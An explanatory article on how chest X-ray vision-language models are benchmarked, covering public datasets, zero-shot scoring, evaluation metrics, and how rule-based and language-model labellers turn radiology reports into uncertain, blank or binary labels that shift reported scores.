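# Evaluating medical vision-language models on chest X-ray benchmarks

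## How chest X-ray models are tested on public datasets

Medical vision-language models are machine-learning systems that process images and text together. For chest X-rays, researchers usually train them on radiographs paired with the reports radiologists wrote during routine care, then compare them on a small group of public datasets. Researchers typically claim that a new model outperforms earlier ones on these datasets. It may identify or locate findings more accurately, or write reports closer to the radiologist's own. A finding is anything a radiologist names on an X-ray, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). How much the improvement matters depends on which images the researchers used, who decided the right answers, and how they calculated the score.

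### The study and its report

A chest X-ray study is the set of images that share one report, usually a frontal view and a lateral (side) view. The frontal view can be posteroanterior (PA), where the beam enters through the back of a standing patient, or anteroposterior (AP), where it enters through the chest, often from a portable machine at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. The heart looks larger on an AP view, and Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) warn in *PadChest* that a model trained on few AP images may mistake this effect of projection for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.

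A chest X-ray report is free text under a few customary headings. The indication gives the reason for the examination, the comparison lists earlier images, the findings describe what is visible, and the impression briefly summarizes what matters most. Many reports lack one or more of these parts. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) found that 83.2% of reports from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC-CXR dataset had an impression section. The language is often hedged. In one of their example reports, the radiologist attributes opacities at the base of both lungs to possible atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), adds that infection is not excluded, and mentions a small effusion "if any".

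The radiologists who wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports had a brief summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in the dataset's main description, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. A report can therefore contain information that no reader could recover from the image alone.

### The public datasets

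Eight datasets recur in published tests, with labels derived from radiology reports or from the X-rays themselves. Report-derived labels usually come from a labeller, a program that reads the report and outputs a label for each finding. Image-derived labels come from radiologists who look at the X-ray without the report.

| Dataset | Size | Origin | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images, 227,835 studies, 65,379 patients | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | Labellers run on the reports, 14 categories |
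| CheXpert | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Labeller run on the reports, 14 categories; radiologists reading the images for 200 validation and 500 test studies |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 frontal images, 30,805 patients | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Text mining of the reports, 14 findings; a radiologist's boxes on 983 images |
| PadChest | More than 160,000 images, about 67,000 patients | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, 2009–2017 | Physicians reading 27% of the (Spanish) reports; a neural network for the rest |
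| OpenI | 7,470 images, 3,955 reports | Indiana hospitals | Human coders reading the reports |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 PA images | Two hospitals in Hanoi, 2018–2020 | Radiologists reading the images, with boxes for 22 findings |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 30,000 frontal images | Subset of the NIH images | Radiologists reading the images, with boxes for possible pneumonia |
| MS-CXR | 1,153 pairs of an image region and a phrase | Subset of MIMIC-CXR | Two radiologists, who drew or checked the boxes |

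MIMIC-CXR is the usual training set because it is large and includes the full English reports. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compares nine families of vision-language model and lists MIMIC-CXR as the pretraining dataset for all of them. The dataset's official test split has 5,159 images from only 293 patients. These are the patients with at least one report in the dataset's manual review, which deliberately over-sampled rarer findings. As a result, 89.1% of the test studies have a finding, compared with 76.5% of the training studies.

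A dataset's name does not always identify the labels used in a test. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the labeller's output for training, but three radiologists labelled the validation studies from the images, and the labels for the 500 test studies are the consensus of five other radiologists. The paper also selects five findings for comparing models: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. A "CheXpert score" in a recent paper normally refers to these five findings on the 500 test studies, a much smaller and more reliably labelled sample than the full dataset of 224,316 images.

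ChestX-ray14 grew out of a smaller release with eight findings, *ChestX-ray8*, which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built by searching the NIH archive for keywords and mining the matching reports. The RSNA (Radiological Society of North America) set reuses those images with new labels. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, recruited 18 radiologists to draw boxes around opacities that could be pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever. The NIH text mining had already tagged half of their 30,000 images with "pneumonia", "infiltration" or "consolidation". Results on the two datasets therefore come from the same hospital and partly from the same patients. Later papers often give a smaller size for the RSNA set. For example, the counts in *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent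 Findings in Chest X-rays* add up to 26,684 (8,851 normal, 11,821 abnormal without pneumonia and 6,012 with signs of pneumonia).

OpenI also has two reported sizes. Its makers collected 8,121 images and 3,996 reports, and *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* lists the final set as 7,470 images and 3,955 reports.

As in the RSNA set, radiologists labelled every VinDr-CXR image by looking at it, but for 28 categories instead of possible pneumonia alone. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training images independently and without clinical information (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020). For the 3,000 test images, two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three readings and settled disagreements. Some findings are very rare. The prevalence of pneumothorax (the share of images in a test set that have it) is 0.6% in the VinDr-CXR test set, or 18 images. In CheXpert's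 training data, the labeller marked 9.2% of studies positive for it.

MS-CXR tests phrase grounding, which means marking the part of an image that a phrase describes. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022) explains that the phrases are real descriptions from reports and dictation, and that they cover eight findings in roughly equal numbers. A newer dataset, described in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (2026), contains 215,381 AP images from intensive care in Aachen, for which radiologists filled in structured, graded reports.

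### Contrastive pretraining

Most models that can classify without labels learn by contrastive pretraining, which requires only that each image be paired with its report. One neural network, the image encoder, turns the X-ray into a vector **v**, a list of numbers. Another, the text encoder, turns the report into a vector **l** with the same number of entries. Training adjusts both networks until the two vectors from one study point in similar directions and vectors from different patients do not. Cosine similarity, S(**v**, **l**), measures how closely the directions match. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

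Fytas and colleagues give a common form of the loss, the quantity that training makes small. Number the studies in a training batch from 1 to N, and write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and report j. The loss for image i is then

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The numerator is the term for the image's own report, and the denominator sums the terms for every report in the batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is the correct report's share of the total, and the loss is zero when that share is 1. Many systems add a mirror term for matching each report to its own image.

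Suppose a batch holds three reports, the temperature τ is 0.1, and an image has similarity 0.6 with its own report and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. The three exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so the correct report's share of their sum is 0.976 and the loss is 0.025. If the second report instead comes from another patient with the same finding and nearly the same wording, its similarity might also be 0.6. The correct report's share then drops to 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.70, even though the second report's high similarity is correct. Training therefore pushes the image away from text that describes it accurately. Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding*, call such pairs noisy negatives. They are common in radiology because phrases like "no pneumothorax" fit many patients.

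Contrastive learning is one of several training objectives. *Restructuring of Categories and Implementation of Guidelines Essential for VLM Adoption* (Tariq, Lahiri and colleagues, 2025) also lists masked prediction, image-text matching, and mixtures of these. In masked prediction, the model fills in hidden words or image regions. In image-text matching, it decides whether an image and a text belong together.

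### Zero-shot scoring

After contrastive pretraining, a model can score images for a finding such as pneumothorax without having been trained on labels for that task, which is called zero-shot classification.

1. The image encoder turns each test image into its vector **v**.
2. The text encoder turns two short prompts, "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", into vectors. These two vectors stay the same for the whole test set.
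3. For each image, the evaluator computes the cosine similarity with the positive prompt, s₊, and with the negative prompt, s₋.
4. The evaluator combines the two into one score, exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)), and ranks the images by it.

The score in step 4 increases with the difference s₊ − s₋, so the temperature changes the scores but never the order of the images. Suppose image A has a similarity of 0.31 to the positive prompt and 0.25 to the negative prompt, and image B has 0.35 and 0.33. With τ = 0.1, their scores are 0.65 and 0.55, so A ranks above B. An evaluator who used only the positive prompt would rank B first. Both conventions are in use. Fytas and colleagues take the highest similarity among several positive prompts ("persistent atelectasis", "mild subsegmental atelectasis") and use no negative prompt. Two papers can therefore report different zero-shot scores for the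 same model on the same images.

The "zero" in "zero-shot" refers to labels. The model has usually trained on about 200,000 reports in which radiologists name pneumothorax or rule it out, so its training data already covers the finding.

Zero-shot scores should also be kept separate from fine-tuned scores, for which researchers add a classifier to the image encoder and train it on labelled images. Model rankings can change with the details of that training. *BenchX* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared nine pretraining methods, retraining them where possible on the same frontal MIMIC-CXR images and tuning each with equal care. Under these conditions, ConVIRT, one of the earliest methods, matched or beat several newer ones. With 1% of the VinDr-CXR training labels, it reached an AUC (a measure of ranking, defined below) of 88.1%, compared with 77.5% for the later MedKLIP.

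### Models that write

A second family of models produces text. The image encoder passes its output to a language model, which writes a report or answers a question one word or word fragment at a time. *CXR-LLaVA* (2025), for example, trained a model on 374,881 images with labels and 217,699 with free-text reports from MIMIC-CXR.

A model that generates text has no built-in similarity score for each finding. The evaluator can compare its report with the radiologist's, or run a labeller on the report and check the resulting labels. These labels are only yes or no, so the evaluator can't use them to rank images. When the model answers questions, the usual score is the share of correct answers. If the software exposes the probability of the word "yes", the evaluator can rank images by it and treat the model like a classifier, but the result then depends on the wording of the question.

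### Sensitivity, specificity, precision, F1 and AUC

Ten images are enough to show how the standard scores work. Four of them have a pneumothorax according to the reference, meaning the labels, boxes or report against which the evaluator scores a model's output. The model gives these scores:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
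| Pneumothorax | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The evaluator needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. At 0.55, the model flags the first five images, three correctly and two incorrectly. It misses one pneumothorax and correctly leaves the other four images unflagged.

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of images with the finding that the model flags: 3/4 = 0.75.
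- Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it leaves alone: 4/6 = 0.67.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really have the finding: 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

Sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 all depend on the threshold. At 0.35, the model flags seven images, including every pneumothorax, which gives a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0.50 and a precision of 0.57. F1 rises by six points to 0.73, although the model has not changed.

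The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids the need to choose a threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from high to low. The AUC is also the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. With four positives and six negatives, there are 24 such pairs. The positive at 0.95 outranks all six negatives, those at 0.80 and 0.70 outrank five each, and the one at 0.40 outranks three. That makes 19 of 24, an AUC of 0.79. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Papers often multiply the AUC by 100, and for datasets with many findings they usually give the mean of the AUCs for the individual findings.

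Fytas and colleagues chose the AUC because the share of positive labels differed widely between their label sources. If the test set held ten copies of each negative image, 60 in all, the AUC would still be 0.79, and sensitivity and specificity would not change. But the 0.55 threshold would now produce 20 false positives and three true positives, so precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.13.

### Where the gains are claimed

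Papers claim gains on three kinds of score. Classification scores, mostly the AUC, measure how well the model distinguishes images with a finding from images without it. Localisation scores compare the region a model marks to the box a radiologist drew. Report scores compare generated text with a radiologist's report.

Lian and colleagues claim the first two together. Their contrastive model, CoNNS, addresses the noisy negatives. They first used a large language model to extract 41 clinical concepts from the MIMIC-CXR reports, recording whether each was present, its location and its character. Training leaves out cross-patient pairs whose texts may well agree, and keeps as negatives those that plainly conflict, such as a left-sided and a right-sided finding. The model compares the text with each small patch of the image, so the patch similarities form a heatmap. The localisation score is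 the share of cases in which the point of highest similarity lies inside the reference box.

| Test set | Images or patients | Score | CoNNS | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestXDet10 | 542 | Localisation | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| MS-CXR (test part) | 167 | Localisation | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| PadChest-GR | 915 | Localisation | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| ChestXDet10 | 542 | AUC | 82.5 | 79.6 |
| OpenI | 7,470 | AUC | 87.1 | 84.7 |
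| ChestX-ray14 | 22,433 | AUC | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| CheXpert | 500 | AUC | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| PadChest-GR | 915 | AUC | 88.1 | 86.1 |

ChestXDet10 has bounding boxes for ten findings, and PadChest-GR is a subset of PadChest with bounding boxes and sentences. CoNNS leads in seven of the eight comparisons, and the difference on CheXpert is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

It is less clear that suppressing noisy negatives produced the lead. Lian and colleagues also trained a version without the suppression. It scored 58.5 on ChestXDet10 localisation, well below the best earlier model, so suppression seems to help with localisation. The AUCs hardly changed: 81.7 on ChestXDet10, 86.9 on OpenI and 82.1 on ChestX-ray14, all still ahead of every earlier model. Most of the classification gain must therefore come from another part of the system. The obvious candidates are the pretrained image encoder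 and the texts that the language model prepared, but Lian and colleagues varied neither in the published comparison.

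## How disease labels are extracted from radiology reports

A model's score against report-derived labels, such as CoNNS's AUC of 81.9 on ChestX-ray14, depends partly on how the labeller treated phrases like "cannot exclude" or "stable". The CheXpert labeller produced the labels for the two largest datasets. Irvin and colleagues wrote it for the Stanford reports, and Johnson and colleagues later ran it on MIMIC-CXR.

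### One report through the CheXpert labeller

Here is an invented impression section:

> 1. Moderate left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion.
> 2. Left basal opacity may represent atelectasis or infection.
> 3. Cannot exclude pneumothorax. No evidence of pulmonary edema.
> 4. Heart size is stable.
> 5. Interval removal of PICC line.

(A PICC line is a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to a large vein near the heart.)

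The labeller first searches the text for mentions, which are phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled by hand. Each phrase belongs to one category but need not be the category's name. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) show in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* that "infection" counts as a mention of pneumonia, and "heart failure" as a mention of edema (fluid in the lung tissue). The invented report has nine mentions.

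The labeller then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It parses the sentence into a graph of grammatical relations and tries some uncertainty rules first, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. In "Cannot exclude pneumothorax", for example, a negation rule that matches "exclude" followed by a finding would mark the pneumothorax as absent, but the rule for "cannot exclude" comes earlier, so the labeller marks it as uncertain.

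Finally, the labeller combines the mentions in each category into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A category with no mentions stays blank.

| Category | Mentions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural Effusion | Left effusion (positive), no right effusion (negative) | Positive |
| Lung Opacity | "opacity", no rule matches | Positive |
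| Support Devices | "PICC line", no rule matches | Positive |
| Atelectasis | "may represent" | Uncertain |
| Pneumonia | "may represent", with "infection" as the mention | Uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "Cannot exclude" | Uncertain |
| Cardiomegaly | "Heart size is stable" | Uncertain |
| Edema | "No evidence of" | Negative |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, Lung Lesion, Consolidation, Pleural Other, Fracture | None | Blank |
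| No Finding | Other categories are positive or uncertain | Blank |

The CheXpert rules can wrongly mark Support Devices as positive when a report describes the removal of PICC lines, because they detect "PICC lines" but miss the negation in "removal". *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a neural-network labeller, reports this error.

The "No Finding" label has its own problems. In the documentation of *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) note that the report "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease." gets no label in any category, because "hyperinflation" is on a list of words that block "No Finding". The same happened to 2,414 studies. In a manual check of 687 reports, a radiologist agreed with only 38% of the labeller's "No Finding" labels.

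On MIMIC-CXR, the labeller processes only one section of each report. It uses the impression if there is one, the findings section for 12.2% of reports, and the last section for the remaining 4.6%. If the radiologist describes a small effusion under "findings" but leaves it out of the impression, the effusion label is blank.

### What "uncertain" and "blank" do to a test set

The labeller has four possible outputs, but an AUC needs two classes. The evaluator must therefore count the uncertain studies as positive, count them as negative, or drop them. Blank studies can count as negative or drop out. (Counting them as positive would make nearly every patient ill.)

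Smit and colleagues published the labeller's output for 190,460 Stanford reports. If an evaluator used all of these reports as a test set, three findings would have the following prevalence.

| Uncertain | Blank | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 15.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Dropped | Negative | 18.6% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Positive | Negative | 31.3% | 19.6% | 10.7% |
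| Negative | Dropped | 49.1% | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Dropped | Dropped | 96.7% | 40.1% | 27.1% |
| Positive | Dropped | 98.3% | 65.8% | 30.0% |

The prevalence of consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) ranges from 7% to 66% on the same reports, depending on how uncertain and blank labels are handled. For atelectasis, dropping both the uncertain and the blank studies leaves only 1,018 negatives, since radiologists seldom write that it is absent. They rule out pneumothorax more often, in 47,566 of these reports, but probably many of those patients were suspected of having one. An AUC that uses only explicit denials as negatives therefore measures a different task from an AUC that uses everyone without a positive label.

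The treatment of uncertain labels can also change a model's AUC. In the ten-image example from the previous section, suppose the report for the image that scored 0.90 was uncertain. Counting the image as negative gives the original AUC of 0.79. Dropping it raises the AUC to 0.90, because the positive image scores higher in 18 of the 20 remaining pairs. Counting it as positive gives 23 of 25 pairs, or 0.92.

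No single way of handling uncertain labels works best for every finding. Irvin and colleagues trained the same network with different methods, then tested it on CheXpert's validation studies, which were labeled from the images. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUC, 0.932 compared with 0.899, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that reports often list "atelectasis versus consolidation" as alternatives, and radiologists who looked at such images often settled on atelectasis.

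The uncertain label also covers two situations. In the MIMIC-CXR-JPG documentation, it applies both to "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated" and to "The cardiac contours are stable". The second sentence expresses no doubt, but it reports only that the heart has not changed since an earlier image, when it could have been large or normal.

Blank labels are hard to interpret because radiologists often leave out normal findings. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, therefore has annotators choose a label for every condition and record separately whether the report mentions it.

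Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues (2024), who compare the labelling of six datasets in *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining*, describe ChestX-ray14's labels as binary and report that the dataset's makers excluded negated and uncertain mentions. Evaluators therefore do not have to decide how to treat those mentions.

### NegBio, CheXbert and language models

NegBio is the older tool behind the ChestX-ray14 labels. Its predecessor, NegEx, looked for a word like "no" within a fixed distance of the finding, whereas NegBio follows grammatical links. For example, in "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax" (from *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)*, 2022), NegBio marks the pneumothorax as absent because it is grammatically linked to "no". *NegBio* (2017) reports an average gain over NegEx of 9.5% in precision and 5.1% in F1 across four datasets.

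NegBio needs another tool to find the mentions. For ChestX-ray14, the makers used two general-purpose medical term finders. Irvin and colleagues tested this combination on 1,000 Stanford reports labelled by two radiologists. It detected mentions of cardiomegaly with an F1 of 0.647, compared with 0.973 for the CheXpert labeller. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues ran NegBio with CheXpert's own list of phrases. The resulting labels conflict with the CheXpert labeller's on at most 2.6% of studies for any category. This agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because both tools miss any phrase that isn't on the list.

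The CheXpert labeller was worse at detecting uncertain mentions in reports from Boston than in reports from Stanford. Its F1 on this task fell from 0.817 to 0.473 for pneumonia and from 0.936 to 0.400 for atelectasis. The 687 Boston reports had only 17 uncertain cases of atelectasis, but they had 62 of pneumonia. Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) saw a similar weakness after adapting the labeller to Portuguese for *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*. For pleural effusion, the adapted labeller had an F1 of 0.925 for detecting mentions and 0.308 for detecting uncertain ones.

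CheXbert replaces the rules with BERT, a neural network for text. Smit and colleagues took a version pretrained on biomedical text and trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeller's output on the Stanford reports. They then trained it further on radiologists' labels for 1,000 reports, adding reworded copies made by translating each report into German and back. On the 687 Boston reports, its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller. This was close to the 0.805 that a second radiologist scored against the first.

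Later labelers used large language models. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on MIMIC-CXR reports and tested it on the same 687 reports. The table gives F1 scores from both papers. Each score in the first column is CheXbert's score for that finding minus the gain that Smit and colleagues report.

| Finding | CheXpert, Smit and colleagues | CheXbert, Smit and colleagues | CheXpert, Abdullah and Kim | CheXbert, Abdullah and Kim | Qwen, Abdullah and Kim |
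|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.764 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| Consolidation | 0.772 | 0.877 | 0.922 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| Edema | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.911 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia | 0.684 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.885 | 0.878 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.882 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
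| Fracture | 0.671 | 0.791 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.743 | 0.798 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

The two papers report quite different scores for the same labellers on the same reports, with the largest gap for fractures. This is probably because Abdullah and Kim gave credit for correct blanks. The radiologist found a fracture mentioned in only 50 of the 687 reports, so a program that always answered "blank" for fractures would be right 93% of the time. F1 scores from different labeller papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same test set. Within Abdullah and Kim's comparison, Qwen and CheXbert do not differ significantly (p = 0.35).

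Larger models can label reports from an instruction alone. In *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025) asked Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical language model, yes-or-no questions about each report. Three radiologists then used the report text to judge a selection of 1,378 labels on which the model and the CheXpert labeller disagreed. Med-PaLM 2 was right in 66% of these cases, the CheXpert labeller was right in 19%, and neither was right in 15%. The radiologists reviewed only disputed labels, so these percentages don't measure overall accuracy.

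Which labeller was more accurate also varied by finding. For cardiomegaly, Med-PaLM 2 was right on 130 of 147 labels and the CheXpert labeller on none. For consolidation, the CheXpert labeller was right on 36 of 53 and Med-PaLM 2 on 14. Most of Med-PaLM 2's errors were on labels that the radiologists called uncertain, an answer the model could not give.

Other comparisons also favour language models, though not all by much. In *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, six language models had average F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 across five findings in CheXpert reports, compared with 0.94 for a fine-tuned BERT. On CT reports about blood clots in the lungs, *Who labels best?* reports F1 scores of 0.98 for the best language models, 0.92 for eight radiologists and 0.81 for a rule-based program. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of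 Report-Derived Labels*, compared GPT-5.4's labels with a public chest CT dataset's existing labels and found 96.4% agreement. CT reports may be easier or harder to label than X-ray reports, so these two results are only a rough guide to labelling X-ray reports.

Running a large model on every report is slow and expensive, so some groups use one to label a training set and then train a smaller model to reproduce its labels. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) trains a relative of BERT this way, and *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) uses the method to expand the labels from 13 findings to 76.

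Language-model labellers still need a rule for ambiguous wording. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) tests its labeller, MAPLEZ, on 350 MIMIC-CXR and 200 NIH reports, counting "uncertain" findings as present and "stable" ones as absent. Under that rule, the heart in the invented report would be labelled normal.

### How firm the manual labels are

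The F1 scores in the table above depend on one radiologist's labels for 687 reports. Park and colleagues labelled 263 of the same pairs of report and finding, and their labels matched the radiologist's for fewer than half. In 87% of the conflicts, the earlier radiologist had left the finding blank. Park and colleagues' readers had to choose one of the four labels for each pair, with no default, which may explain much of the disagreement. These pairs were also unusually hard, since each came from a dispute between two labellers.

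The radiologist may also have worked from an earlier version of the text. Two of the 687 study numbers do not appear in the released dataset, which leaves 685 usable reports. The report total also differs between the 2019 paper (227,835) and the dataset's web page (227,943). Neither discrepancy proves that the wording changed. If the wording did change, a labeller could be marked wrong for correctly labelling a sentence that the radiologist never saw.

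### CheXpert against CheXbert in two hospital systems

Chandrashekar and colleagues compared the CheXpert labeller with CheXbert on MIMIC-CXR and on outpatient X-rays from the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system in Boston. For cardiomegaly, the two disagreed on 39.1% of MIMIC-CXR studies (88,995 of 227,827) and 13.7% of VA studies (12,459 of 91,020). Both totals include studies whose reports never mention the heart.

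Most of the MIMIC-CXR disagreements seem to involve blanks. Based on Johnson and colleagues' published counts, the CheXpert labeller gave a cardiomegaly label of any kind to at most about 72,000 studies. The two labellers agreed on 55,531 of those, so they disagreed on at most about 16,000. In the other 73,000 disagreements, the CheXpert labeller must have left the finding blank while CheXbert did not.

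CheXbert and the CheXpert labeller may have processed different parts of the report. Their pneumothorax labels differ on 44.1% of MIMIC-CXR studies, yet both labellers score above 0.88 against the same radiologist in Smit and colleagues' test. Two programs that accurate could hardly differ so often on the same text. If CheXbert processed the findings section as well as the impression, it would have picked up many routine denials, such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", that the CheXpert labeller did not process. These conflicts disappear when an evaluator counts both blank and negative as absent, so the 39.1% probably overstates how far the two test sets would differ.

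The 13.7% on the VA studies is lower, but it had a clear effect on scores. The CheXpert labeller marked 31,461 VA images positive for cardiomegaly, and CheXbert marked 21,151. The same image classifier had a cardiomegaly AUC of 0.753 against CheXpert's labels and 0.862 against CheXbert's. Changing the labeller therefore raised the AUC by about eleven points, which would be a large gain in a paper about a new model. For pneumonia the AUC rose from 0.683 to 0.755, while for pleural effusion it barely changed, from 0.920 to 0.927. The higher AUC is consistent with CheXbert's labels being cleaner, but Chandrashekar and colleagues had no manual labels to confirm this.

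### Why the errors are systematic

A rule-based labeller makes the same mistake every time a particular phrase appears, whereas a human annotator's mistakes are more scattered. For example, the CheXpert labeller marks pneumonia as positive when the radiologist writes that it "is completely resolved", and cardiomegaly as positive when the heart is "slightly larger but still within normal range". Such wording is typical of follow-up examinations, so the errors are likely to be concentrated in patients who have had several X-rays, and in the reports of radiologists who favour those phrases.

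Extraction errors appear to be common. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two experts check the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. At least one expert disagreed with the label for 71 of them, and for 61 of those the report itself supported the expert. Many of these were images that an expert relabelled as "No Finding", which points to missed negations. (The next section covers cases in which the report and the image disagree.)

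A model trained on a labeller's output can also learn the labeller's mistakes. Before building the final CheXbert, Smit and colleagues trained a BERT model only on the CheXpert labeller's output. Its F1 was 0.977 against the same labeller's labels on held-out Stanford reports, and 0.755 against a radiologist's labels on the Boston reports. Some of that drop must come from the change of hospital, but the model also repeated specific labeller errors, including those on the resolved pneumonia, the slightly larger heart and the removed PICC line.

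An image model can learn the labeller's mistakes if the mislabelled patients look different on the X-ray. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Pneumonia is present in 100, and in another 50 it has resolved but the labeller has marked it as positive. Model A gives the 100 true cases the highest scores but does not separate the 50 resolved cases from the other 850 images. Model B has learned from similar labels to recognise faint residual changes, and ranks all 150 above the rest, in no particular order.

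| Reference | AUC of model A | AUC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's output | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Model A interprets the images more accurately but scores lower when the labeller's output is used as the reference. Random label errors would usually lower both models' scores, but this kind of error favours the model that learned to reproduce it.

Vision-language models can benefit in this way without training on labels. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR reports learns which findings the Boston radiologists tend to mention, and the test labels come from reports by the same department. If those radiologists often leave small effusions out of the impression for very ill patients, a model that gives such patients low effusion scores will look more accurate than one that detects the fluid. Similarly, when CheXbert labels both a generated report and the radiologist's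 report, a phrase that it mislabels in both counts as a match.

Irvin and colleagues called ChestX-ray14 a problematic benchmark because its test labels came from an automatic labeller, and they gave CheXpert a test set labelled by radiologists. An easier check is to score the models again using labels from a different labeller. CheXbert is only a partial check on results with CheXpert labels, because it was trained first on the CheXpert labeller's output and then on radiologists' labels.

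## Scoring against the report or against the image

Labels extracted correctly from a report can still fail to match the X-ray. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images from each label class in ChestX-ray14 and judged whether the labelled finding was visible. Wang and colleagues had measured their text mining against reports and found a precision of 100% for cardiomegaly, 99% for atelectasis and 93% for pleural effusion. On the images, precision was 70%, 80% and 74% under a rule that accepted any plausible sign of the finding, and 52%, 50% and 70% under a rule closer to clinical practice. Part of the gap may be text-mining error, since Wang and colleagues took their figures from OpenI reports and not from the NIH's own. But Oakden-Rayner attributes much of it to the reports, which often describe the images incompletely.

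### What each reader knows

A radiologist writes a report to answer a clinician's question, and often leaves out findings that the clinician already knows about or that would not change the patient's care. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images and another group labeled the same studies from the reports. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts and the report readers found 37, but only about 13 patients were in both counts. For medical devices and foreign bodies, the counts were 186 and 81. Most disagreements came from findings that needed no action, such as catheters, unchanged abnormalities and age-related wear of the spine.

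Consolidation, by contrast, had more cases in the reports (257) than on the images (143). Pus, blood and fluid from heart failure can all fill the air spaces, and each appears as a white area on the X-ray. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever can choose a specific word, while a reader with only the image has to guess or use the broader term "lung opacity". Oakden-Rayner thinks pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration can rarely be distinguished without clinical information, yet ChestX-ray14 has a separate label for each. Irvin and colleagues acknowledged that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis but kept it among CheXpert's 14 categories to represent images that suggest infection.

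### Cohen's kappa and the CheXpert test set

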